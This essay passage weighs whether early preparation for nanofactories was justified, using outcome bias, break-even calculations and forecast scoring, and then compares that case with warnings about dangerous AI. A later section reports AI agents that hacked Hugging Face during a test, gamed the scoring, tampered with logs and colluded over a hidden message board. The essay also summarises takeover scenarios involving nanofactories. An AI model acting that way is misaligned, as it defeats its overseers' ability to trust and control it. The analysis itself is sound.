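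None of these studies uses a fair sample of preparation for new capabilities. To get one, researchers would have to collect warnings before knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every warning put to a parliament's science committee over a chosen ten years. The list would include dull warnings, and dangers that arrived whether or not anyone had prepared for them. Researchers would also have to decide beforehand what counts as arrival, record what each preparation cost, and have several people judge the results independently. They would then need to estimate what would have happened without the preparation, perhaps by comparing countries that acted with similar ones that did not.

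Even then, the answer would depend on the study's cutoff date. Seabed mining would have counted as a false alarm in a study that ended in 1995, but it may not in one that ends in 2035.

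## How to judge preparation for something that does not happen

Few people would call a homeowner's fire insurance a mistake because the house did not burn in thirty years. It could have burned, and the premiums were small compared with the loss a fire would have caused. People who defend early preparation for nanofactories can likewise argue that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's decision to prepare should be judged by what it knew at the time, not by the absence of nanofactories in 2026. Critics can answer that anyone can relabel a failed forecast as a sensible precaution, and that outsiders can check results more easily than reasons.

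### Good decisions with bad results

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in five experiments. In one of them, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. The experimenters asked eight of the students whether results ought to affect such ratings. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

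Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found a larger effect. The effect held even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

The bias also makes turning down a gamble look wiser when the gamble would have failed. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 when told the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when told it would have paid $300. Similarly, officials who ignored nanofactories look wise in 2026 whether or not they had a good reason at the time.

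Results are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was, though. Baron and Hershey point out that an evaluator often doesn't know what the decision maker knew, and a bad result is then some sign of bad reasoning, especially if the decision maker has a motive to hide it. This hardly applies to the Center, which published its reasoning at length. But results also help people estimate the odds in similar cases, and the absence of nanofactories matters for those estimates.

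A more serious weakness of the comparison with fire insurance is that insurers know how often houses burn. About 5 per cent of insured American homeowners make a claim of some kind each year, and fire and lightning claims paid an average of $83,991 between 2018 and 2022, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Strategies for a hassle free home insurance claim* (2024). The economist Frank Knight explained in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that nobody can say whether a particular building will burn, but an insurer with many buildings can count past fires and turn an unpredictable loss into a steady cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can only estimate, because there are too few similar decisions to count. The first nanofactory is an extreme case, because there are no earlier ones to count.

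Insurers themselves become cautious when they can't quantify a risk. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) reports that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $35 billion, and that most of them then stopped covering terrorism until the US government offered to share the losses. In SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty*, the economist John Kay summarises the argument he and fellow economist Mervyn King make that treating unmeasurable uncertainty as measurable risk has led to policy errors.

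Knight nevertheless thought that the distinction makes no difference to someone facing a single decision, who has to act on some degree of confidence. That seems right. An invented probability is dangerous if people mistake it for a measurement, but it can still help work out what someone would have to believe for a decision to make sense.

### The break-even rule

Let *C* be the cost of preparing, *L* the loss if the disaster happens, *p* the probability of the disaster without preparation, and *r* the share of the loss that preparation would avert. On average, preparing saves *p* × *r* × *L*. It therefore pays if

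*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

To use the rule, one only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the break-even point. Mueller and Stewart applied it to the extra $75 billion a year that American governments were spending on domestic security by 2009. They generously assumed that this money averted 45 per cent of the losses from terrorism. If a typical attack does $100 million of damage, the spending breaks even only if there would otherwise be 1,667 successful attacks a year.

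For nanofactories, $10 million is a reasonable figure for *C*, enough to fund the non-profits for five years at the $2 million a year estimated earlier. That estimate does not look too low, since GiveWell lists revenue of $814,135 for the Foresight Institute in 2013 and $2,194 for the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. GiveWell found no figure for the Center. Let *L* be $1 trillion, which is five times Mueller and Stewart's figure for the attacks of 2001 and a fifth of their figure for a nuclear explosion in a crowded city. Let *r* be 1 per cent, which could mean a 2 per cent chance that governments would adopt a plan that halved the loss. The preparation is then worth its cost if *p* exceeds 1 in 1,000.

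This *p* is the probability of a disaster, which is lower than the probability that nanofactories arrive. Someone who gave nanofactories a 1 per cent chance of arriving while the work was still useful, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a trillion-dollar loss if they did, would be at the break-even point.

The table shows how the break-even probability changes with the other assumptions, keeping the cost at $10 million.

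| Loss | If preparation averts 1% | If preparation averts 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| $5 trillion | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| $1 quadrillion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The estimate of *r* has the least support, although people usually argue about *p* and *L*. The Center had little basis for thinking that its plan for locked nanofactories would be adopted or would work, and if *r* was 0.01 per cent, only someone who thought disaster fairly likely should have paid for the work. The value of *r* can also be negative. If governments had acted on Phoenix's earlier view of the safest path and his later view was right, preparing would have made things worse, and no probability of disaster could have justified it.

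Preparation also has to do more than break even, because the money could have done more good elsewhere, as Roache and her opponents agreed. Mueller and Stewart cite a panel assembled by the political scientist Bjorn Lomborg, which estimated that $2 billion spent on vaccination and nutrition could save more than 1.5 million lives, or one for every $1,333. At that price, $10 million saves 7,500 people. With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *r* at 1 per cent, preparation saves as many only if the disaster would kill at least 750 million. The panel may have been too optimistic, but even if saving a life costs ten times as much, the disaster would have to kill at least 75 million.

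### When the imagined loss is enormous

The table's bottom row suggests an objection to the rule. Anyone who wants money for a project can imagine a larger loss, which lowers the probability needed to justify the spending. Gray goo would end all life on Earth. If someone values that loss at a quadrillion dollars, a one in a million chance is enough. If they also count all the people who would otherwise have lived in future centuries, almost any chance is enough.

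Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave this problem its usual name in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). In it, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a vast number of happy days. Pascal hardly believes him, but the mugger can always make up for that doubt by promising more.

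Yudkowsky's more mathematical version starts from a common rule that assigns higher probabilities to simpler hypotheses. But a very short expression can stand for a very large number. In a notation that uses arrows for repeated powers, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high. The extra arrow makes the hypothesis only slightly more complicated, so its probability falls much more slowly than the stakes rise.

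One reply is that equally unlikely stories point the other way. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* notes that the mugger might be an evil tempter, in which case paying would be a mistake. The security analyst Bruce Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, similarly argues that a nuclear power station might melt down, but that without it an electricity shortage might cause society to collapse. Publicising nanofactories might help governments control them, or it might give a general the idea of building one. The reply works only when neither story has better evidence than the other.

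The same post proposes limiting the product of probability and stakes, so that beyond some point imagining a bigger disaster adds nothing. This blocks the mugger's argument, but somebody still has to choose the limit. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues instead that some probabilities are too small to matter, and admits that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A cut-off can also lead someone to ignore an important risk, because a 1 per cent risk consists of ten thousand risks of one in a million, each of which might be dismissed separately.

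A more practical reply is to require a positive reason for the probability itself. Drexler's calculations and the example of the ribosome are such reasons, though people disagree about how strong they are. "Nobody can rule it out" is not, because it is equally true whether the probability is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. Mueller and Stewart add that anyone worried about a nuclear bomb should spend money on stopping nuclear bombs, not use the fear to justify security spending in general. In terms of the rule, a larger *L* strengthens the case only for projects that have a real effect on that particular loss.

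These replies do not weaken the modest case for preparing, because a probability of one in 1,000 is far larger than those in the 2007 version of Pascal's mugging. Advocates whose calculations favored preparing only if they included extinction had a much weaker case than those who worried about an arms race.

### What non-arrival teaches

Suppose that three people in 2005 estimated the chance of nanofactories by 2020. An enthusiast said 95 per cent, a cautious person said 5 per cent, and a sceptic said 0.1 per cent, so they gave non-arrival a chance of 5, 95 and 99.9 per cent. Non-arrival favours one estimate over another by the ratio of these chances. That ratio is 99.9 to 5, or about 20 to 1, for the sceptic over the enthusiast, but only 99.9 to 95, or about 1.05 to 1, for the sceptic over the cautious person.

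How far this should change anyone's mind depends on what they thought before. Someone who found the two equally credible should now consider the sceptic about 20 times as credible as the enthusiast, while someone who found the enthusiast nine times as credible should now favour the sceptic by about 20 to 9.

More important for judging preparation, the lack of an arrival by 2020 barely helps to show whether the sceptic or the cautious person was right. If a 5 per cent chance of arrival implied even a one in ten chance of disaster, the cautious person's *p* was 1 in 200, well above the break-even point of 1 in 1,000. The sceptic's was 1 in 10,000, well below it, so the cautious person wanted to spend the $10 million and the sceptic did not. It would take about 60 similar forecasts, on independent subjects and all ending in non-arrival, to favour the sceptic by 20 to 1. Somebody would also have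 to choose the 60 before knowing how they turned out, to avoid the selection problem that spoils most lists of false alarms.

What laboratories could do by 2020 is more informative than the missed date. If researchers had built most of a nanofactory by then and run out of money, the enthusiast would have been wrong about the timing but right about much of the chemistry. Instead, they could form only a few chosen chemical bonds, which counts heavily against the enthusiast and somewhat against anyone who expected steady progress.

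### Scoring the Center's dates

Meteorologists score probability forecasts with a standard method that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each forecast's score is the square of the difference between the probability, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and somebody who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

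The Center gave dates but no percentages, so the probabilities in this table are assumptions about what its words meant.

| The Center's original claim | Assumed probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "might" exist by 2010 | 30% | 0.09 |
| "likely" by 2015 | 70% | 0.49 |
| "almost certainly" by 2020 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Average | | 0.49 |

The average score is about twice as bad as tossing a coin. Milder readings of 10, 55 and 90 per cent bring it down to 0.37, still worse than a coin. Treder's revised 2008 timeline does no better. All its dates have passed too, and even if "more plausibly" meant only 60 per cent, the average is 0.45. Phoenix's 2003 forecast that there was very little doubt about arrival within three decades cannot be scored until 2033.

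This is less damning than it looks because the three claims concern the same event, so the Center made one large mistake rather than three. The Center also deserves some credit for giving dates. In 1996 the terrorism scholar Walter Laqueur wrote that some terrorist groups would "almost certainly" use weapons of mass destruction "in the foreseeable future". Mueller and Stewart quote this as a failed prediction, but it has no date, so nobody can say exactly when it failed. Treder even liked the science-fiction writer David Brin's idea of a public registry of predictions, although the Center's own predictions would have done badly in it.

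The Brier rule is also a poor way to compare forecasts of rare disasters. If nothing happens, a forecast of 5 per cent scores 0.0025 and one of 0.1 per cent scores almost zero, so a sceptic who says 0.1 per cent about everything will have an excellent record until a disaster happens. When one does, the two forecasts score 0.90 and 0.998. That difference looks small, even though the first forecast gave the disaster 50 times the chance.

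The Center was a bad forecaster, but it may still have been right to prepare, since even a much lower probability could have justified a $10 million effort. Its mistake about the dates matters mainly because it used those dates to argue that the work could not wait.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can be better than either preparing or ignoring the danger. Suppose somebody monitors the field for 20 years at $100,000 a year and begins the $10 million of policy work only if nanofactories start to look close. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *r* × *L* is $10 billion, starting the policy work immediately costs $10 million and is worth $10 million on average. Waiting costs a little over $2 million on average, so it is the better choice unless there is at least an 80 per cent chance that the warning signs will come too late.

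If *p* is 5 per cent, the early work is worth $500 million, and waiting is better only if the chance of a late warning is below about 1.5 per cent. People who put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent were consistent in refusing to wait. Much of the argument about timing was therefore about how likely disaster was.

The chance of a late warning seems to have been low, since the people GiveWell interviewed expected close observers to see nanofactories coming, barring a secret programme. And if policy research could achieve little until people agreed that the technology was feasible, early work had both a lower *r* and a higher chance of being wasted. But some work has to start before any warning. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and the signs appear only five years before the technology, monitoring alone will not leave enough time.

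Preparation is easier to justify if it is useful even when the danger never arrives. If *S* is the value of those other uses, the rule becomes *p* > (*C* − *S*) / (*r* × *L*). When *S* is half of *C*, the required probability halves, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The scenarios in the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nano Tomorrows* series gave readers no reason to look for work that would be useful without nanofactories, because they were all written on the assumption that nanofactories were coming.

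By this standard, the experiments the National Research Council committee recommended were a better investment than most of the policy papers. Removing hydrogen atoms from silicon one at a time has helped people build quantum processors, whereas a rule about encrypting a replicator's blueprint is useful only if replicators exist. Promoters will claim side benefits for almost anything, so it is safer to count only those they named in advance.

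### The cost of crying wolf

A warning that doesn't come true may make people ignore the next one. Most of the evidence comes from weather forecasting. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a higher proportion of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that proportion was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths.

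Other studies have found that false alarms have less effect. In 1996 people on the coast of the Carolinas received evacuation orders for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, within two months. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether residents left. People may treat hurricanes differently because they can follow the storm on television for days and judge for themselves.

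In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants used advice that sometimes gave false alarms to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of frost led them to follow it more often and make better decisions. On this evidence, the Center would have done less harm to later warnings by saying "perhaps 5 per cent by 2020" than by saying "almost certainly", although it would also have attracted less attention.

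Even a small loss of trust could be expensive. If a false alarm makes officials 1 per cent less likely to heed a later warning, and heeding it would save $10 billion, the expected cost is $100 million, ten times the cost of the preparation. Adding this to *C* raises the break-even probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90. The person who gives the false alarm seldom bears this cost. Michael Sheehan, a former New York counterterrorism official whom Mueller and Stewart quote, complained that when nothing happens, "the exaggerators are rarely held accountable".

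It is hard to say how much of this applies to nanofactories. Tornado warnings reach the same households repeatedly, whereas most people never heard the Center's warning. Any loss of trust was probably confined to scientists, officials and journalists who followed the subject, and nobody has measured it.

### Six tests

These questions depend only on what people could have known at the time, except the last, which is about how they behaved as evidence came in.

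- Was the probability defensible? "Almost certainly by 2020" was not, given how little chemistry anyone had demonstrated by 2005. Phoenix's more modest claim, that nobody could rule out nanofactories and that this justified some effort, was defensible but needed a number.
- Did the effort break even at a probability that a sceptic might accept? At $10 million it did if it could avert 1 per cent of a trillion-dollar loss. If it could avert only 0.01 per cent, it did not.
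- Would the same case work for any imagined catastrophe? The case based on gray goo comes close to this, because its force lies almost entirely in the size of the loss. The case based on cheap weapons does not.
- Could the work have waited? Most of it could, since a close observer would probably have had years of warning. Monitoring and a few basic experiments were worth starting at once.
- Was it useful if nanofactories never came? The experiments were, and so were some of the Arizona centre's methods. The replicator guidelines and the plan for locked factories were not.
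- Did the people preparing change course when the evidence changed? Phoenix did, on the question of the safest path. The Center as a whole changed its dates but not its conclusion that the matter was urgent.

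## What the case shows about preparing for dangerous AI

People who doubt the dangers of AI can use the history of nanofactories as an argument. In the 2000s a small group of intelligent people calculated that a new technology would grow exponentially and might kill everyone, and they told governments to hurry. The technology did not arrive. Some of the same people now say much the same about AI, so the doubters can argue that a government that prepares for dangerous AI is probably repeating the mistake.

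### Similar people, similar reasoning

Some of the same people were involved in debates about both nanotechnology and AI. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) paired nanotechnology with machine intelligence as technologies that might decide whether humanity has a future. Bostrom joined the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's task force three years later, and Bostrom (2009) still discussed nanotechnology weapons alongside superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, guessed when he was about 20 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. The 2003 Act also listed AI and self-replicating machines together.

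The warnings about nanotechnology and AI also rest on similar reasoning. A nanofactory could build another nanofactory, and an AI system that is good at AI research could help design a better one, which would design the next one faster. In both cases, the warning is that progress will be slow at first and then suddenly speed up, giving the leading country or company a decisive advantage and leaving governments no time to write laws.

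Sceptics can also point out that the quality of the argument was a poor guide to whether the technology would arrive. The National Research Council's committee found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, yet twenty years later nobody has built even the first machine tool for a nanofactory. Sceptics can therefore argue that people should not rush to act on an argument about AI merely because nobody has refuted it.

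Few critics have worked out this comparison in detail. Philip Ball comes closest in *Techno-pipe dreams*, which compares superintelligent AI today to gray goo in the late 1990s, each feared as the creation that might bring about our downfall. The essay's subtitle is a plea not to "get tricked again by Silicon Valley's magical thinking". According to a review in Lawfare, a book by Adam Becker traces the beliefs of many AI leaders to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who were all imagining such futures long before ChatGPT.

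Other comparisons are about money. Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing?* compares the promises of nanotechnology investors in the 2000s with those of OpenAI's Sam Altman, and warns about "false prophets". It appeared in January 2025, just after the chip maker Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value, but its author expected AI to last, as ordinary nanotechnology had. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a nanotechnology graduate, does not predict that AI will fail either. Both compare AI with nanotechnology in the broad sense, which includes computer chips and the fatty particles in mRNA vaccines. Nanotechnology in that sense did arrive, so these comparisons don't support the view that dangerous AI will never arrive.

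Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made a more general version of the argument in an older *Scientific American* column, where he wrote that apocalyptic predictions have a "zero percent historical success rate". The rate must be zero, because nobody would be left to record a success. Warnings of smaller disasters have a better record. More than half of the health warnings Mazur checked were valid.

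The failure of the nanofactory forecast is a reason to be somewhat more doubtful about similar warnings of dangerous AI. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a rate from few cases, gives (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* trials. For someone with no idea how often such warnings come true, the estimate is one half before any trials and falls to one third after a single failure. Direct evidence about AI can easily outweigh this change.

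Who makes a forecast is also weak evidence of whether it will come true. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029, according to the Soft Machines post *The slow road to digital matter*. The nanotechnology forecast failed and the AI forecast may fail too, but Jones, who wrote the post and has little sympathy for Kurzweil's vision, says nobody can doubt the huge progress in AI. Drexler was one of the calmer voices on AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI was more likely to develop as a collection of specialised services than as a single agent with goals of its own, and that some common fears of a takeover were therefore overdone.

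### One survey about both dangers

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. On the last morning Yudkowsky spoke about AI, and after a coffee break Treder and Phoenix spoke about molecular manufacturing. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were some of the median answers:

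| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Respondents' median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19 per cent. They thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely than AI to kill a million people and equally likely to kill everyone. For AI, the median was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that many respondents thought an AI able to kill a billion people would also kill everyone.

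Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. The survey was informal, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The respondents were also unlikely to be neutral, since they had chosen to spend several days at a conference about catastrophes.

The forecast of a 5 per cent risk from nanotechnology weapons by 2100 has not failed, though a sceptic can say that the same people gave dangerous AI the same probability and that nanotechnology weapons now look very remote. If the 5 per cent is spread evenly over the 92 years to 2100, only about one percentage point of it falls before the end of 2026, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence against the forecast. The lack of progress in the laboratory is much stronger evidence against it.

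The survey's estimates for AI and nanotechnology both rested on theoretical arguments about machines that nobody had built, so in 2008 a sceptic had no strong reason to treat the two dangers differently. Researchers have since become less worried about nanotechnology. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, who worked at the institute behind the survey, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 1 in 10. He gave 1 in 50 for a group of other man-made dangers that included nanotechnology. Someone who was simply attached to predicting catastrophe would have had no reason to become less worried about nanotechnology.

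### What has happened in AI since

Today's AI systems write software, look for security holes and work for hours towards a goal, and the warnings about AI concern machines that do these same things much better. Nobody knows how far the current methods will go, but engineers are at least improving the abilities in question. The word "nanotechnology" misled many people because it covered both sunscreens and imagined nanofactories, and a sceptic could reasonably ask whether "AI" also covers both an ordinary product and an imaginary danger. The difference is that making a better sunscreen brings nobody closer to building a nanofactory.

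People preparing for dangerous AI can measure its improvement. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. When they said six months, an estimate of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

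Benjamin Todd argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he had a stake in the result, but he also judged his own forecasts to be poor. He had expected AI models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology made the opposite error of expecting too much.

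This evidence is limited because it covers only eighteen months and because mathematics is unusually easy for a computer to practise and check. A high score on a mathematics test does not show that a system could run a company or plan a war. Todd's comparison rules out the claim that AI warnings rest on stalled technology, but it cannot show that progress will continue until AI systems become dangerous.

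The difference in funding is just as large. Gizmodo reported that nanotechnology start-ups had received billions of dollars of venture capital and AI companies hundreds of billions. The proper comparison is with molecular manufacturing, and Phoenix thought the whole world spent about $1 million a year on that. Over 25 years that would be $25 million, so AI companies have received thousands of times as much. Investors can be wrong, and according to the essay on nanotechnology and AI, they may abandon AI abruptly if they stop believing in its grandest promises. Public funding for nanotechnology was steadier, at about $45 billion in the United States since 2001. But molecular manufacturing never had a large programme, unlike AI, which has several.

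Treder and Phoenix, who warned about molecular manufacturing, were outsiders to chemistry, and the chemists and physicists who examined the technology mostly doubted that it was near. In AI, by contrast, some of the field's leading scientists are giving the warnings. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that modern AI depends on, called the figure "not unreasonable".

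This does not give Ball more confidence in the warnings. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, because warning that a product might destroy the world implies that it is very powerful, and that journalists defer too readily to the people who build it. He is right that building a system does not make someone an expert on how societies collapse. But his explanation fits company executives better than Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely. It also fits the nanotechnology case badly, because the trade association lobbied against even a study of molecular manufacturing. Companies may gain or lose from frightening talk, so we cannot tell from a commercial motive alone whether a warning is true.

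### The agents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions.

OpenAI then let two employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had worked out a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to obtain the answers.

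OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary of the investigation, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 took part in the attack.

Nobody died, and the agents were trying to do well on a test, not to seize power. A sceptic can fairly call the incident a computer security failure that better isolation would have prevented. But people who worry about AI had long predicted this kind of behaviour, in which a system trained to get high scores gets them in ways its makers never wanted. The incident also shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale without permission and do damage outside the laboratory. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens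 of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

Nothing comparable happened with molecular manufacturing. No replicator ever escaped from a laboratory, because nobody had built one.

### Where the likeness holds

No AI system has killed large numbers of people or taken control of a country, which are the harms people fear most from AI. Hubinger's 10 per cent and the 5 per cent in the 2008 survey are both personal judgements, and there are no past cases from which to calculate either figure. Someone could accept all of METR's findings and still think extinction extremely unlikely. Nordmann's complaint about sentences that begin with "if" and end with an urgent duty also applies to some writing about AI, particularly where the author never says how likely the "if" is.

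Some AI scenarios depend on molecular machines. In 2022 Yudkowsky described how a superintelligent AI might defeat humanity. It would email genetic sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then trick someone into mixing the proteins. These would form a simple nanofactory, which would build diamond-like "bacteria" that multiply in the air using sunlight. The bacteria would spread around the world, enter people's blood and kill everyone at once. Using proteins to build the first nanofactory closely resembles Drexler's 1981 plan, and the bacteria are a form of gray goo controlled by an AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also considers an AI that secretly spreads nanofactories across the world and has them all produce weapons at the same moment.

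Anyone who doubts that nanofactories are possible should give such stories less weight. Jones goes further and doubts that AI would help much. He thinks Drexler's followers drew the wrong lessons from biology, and more intelligence would not make a bad design work, though a superhuman researcher might develop molecular manufacturing quickly if politics had been the obstacle. This is a good objection to diamond machinery in the bloodstream, but it is less reassuring about molecular technology in general, because an intelligent machine could also conclude that Jones is right and copy the soft, wet methods of living cells. AI has already greatly improved protein design.

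AI could be dangerous without nanofactories. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) lists an unstoppable disease designed by AI and a nuclear war among the possibilities that researchers have raised, and pathogens and nuclear weapons already exist. Without molecular machines, such scenarios mostly become slower and harder to hide. An AI that had to work through human laboratories, armies and power stations would need more time and more helpers than one that could build everything it wanted from air and sunlight, so people would have more chances to notice and stop it. This makes a sudden takeover without warning less likely, but it is not a reason to ignore slower ones.

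People also disagree about how fast AI will advance, as they did about nanofactories. In 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then advances to superintelligence, all within 2027. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's speed. By July 2026 they had raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the advance from automated programming to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and the middle of 2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further unless AI itself sped up the research.

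This dispute is about a gap of months or a few years in a technology that is advancing. In 2008, molecular manufacturing had no rate of progress to compare with the Center's forecast. But Lifland and Kokotajlo's percentage covers only the part of the scenario that they could check. The danger depends on the leap from automated programming to superintelligence, which is still a prediction.

The best argument for a slower timetable comes from researchers who accept that AI is advancing quickly. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones.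 They take seriously the idea that AI may automate AI research, but do not assume this would lead to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence.

Their argument does not depend on AI stalling, and the history of most technologies supports it. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Advocates of nanofactories expected them to be an exception because a nanofactory could make its own successors and everything else its owner needed, but they probably underestimated how much else would have had to change. People who expect AI to transform the economy in a year or two may be making the same mistake.

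But slow adoption gives less protection against agents that act without permission. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face even though it had not adopted them. Criminals and armies may also change their habits faster than hospitals and schools. Kapoor and colleagues are therefore more convincing about jobs and economic growth than about the dangers that most worry METR. Their proposal for resilience is sound under either view, since secure computers and well-prepared hospitals are useful even if superintelligence never arrives.

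### Lessons that others have drawn

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley think nanotechnology was a success that holds lessons for AI. In a 2023 article for The Conversation, they argue that the field avoided a public backlash and laid the foundations for useful products by involving many kinds of people early, including activists and others with no technical training. They say this approach led to partnerships, agreed standards and work at the OECD. They complained that the White House was then mainly consulting the heads of AI companies and that Senate hearings favoured technical experts.

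Maynard helped to lead this work, as he says, but the record supports only part of the claim. The OECD's safety tests and the international standards are useful. But the surveys show little sign of a backlash for engagement to prevent, and nobody has identified a decision that the National Citizens' Technology Forum changed. The chips and vaccines that succeeded would probably have found customers without this work.

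A narrower version of the lesson has better support. The toxicologists and workplace-safety specialists who dealt with nanotubes were useful because they understood the kind of harm in question and could test for it. For AI, that suggests bringing in people who know about epidemics, computer security, banking and elections before something goes wrong in those fields. It also helps if they can get usable facts, which DuPont's legal duty to report its rat experiment provided and France's register mostly did not. The public also has a claim to be heard because AI will affect everyone, whether or not consultation makes technology safer.

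In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas draw almost the opposite lesson, treating nanotechnology as an example of failure. They worry about the quarrel between people who study AI's present harms, such as biased software, and people who study future catastrophes. If each group attacks the other, they argue, officials may treat both as interest groups and listen to neither. In their account, the exchange between Drexler and Smalley reduced nanotechnology to a caricature, and a divided community lost its chance to promote responsible development as a result. They rely partly on a case study, *Bounding an emerging technology*. According to its abstract, popular science media turned a set of uncertainties into two irreconcilable positions, and this influenced policy and research.

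The description of the debate is fair, because most of the interesting questions lay between Smalley's "impossible" and the advocates' "inevitable", and the public argument gave them little space. The debate's effect on policy is harder to find, since Baum published the full exchange in December 2003, after Congress had already passed the Act without the feasibility study. The quarrel probably harmed Drexler's side by giving chemists another reason to avoid the subject, but it does not seem to have harmed people who worked on ordinary nanomaterials, since US spending on safety research more than doubled between 2005 and 2010.

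Stix and Maas contrast nanotechnology with two successes. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA, and scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. Unity may have helped these scientists, but their task was also easier because recombinant DNA and missiles already existed, so everyone was at least arguing about the same thing.

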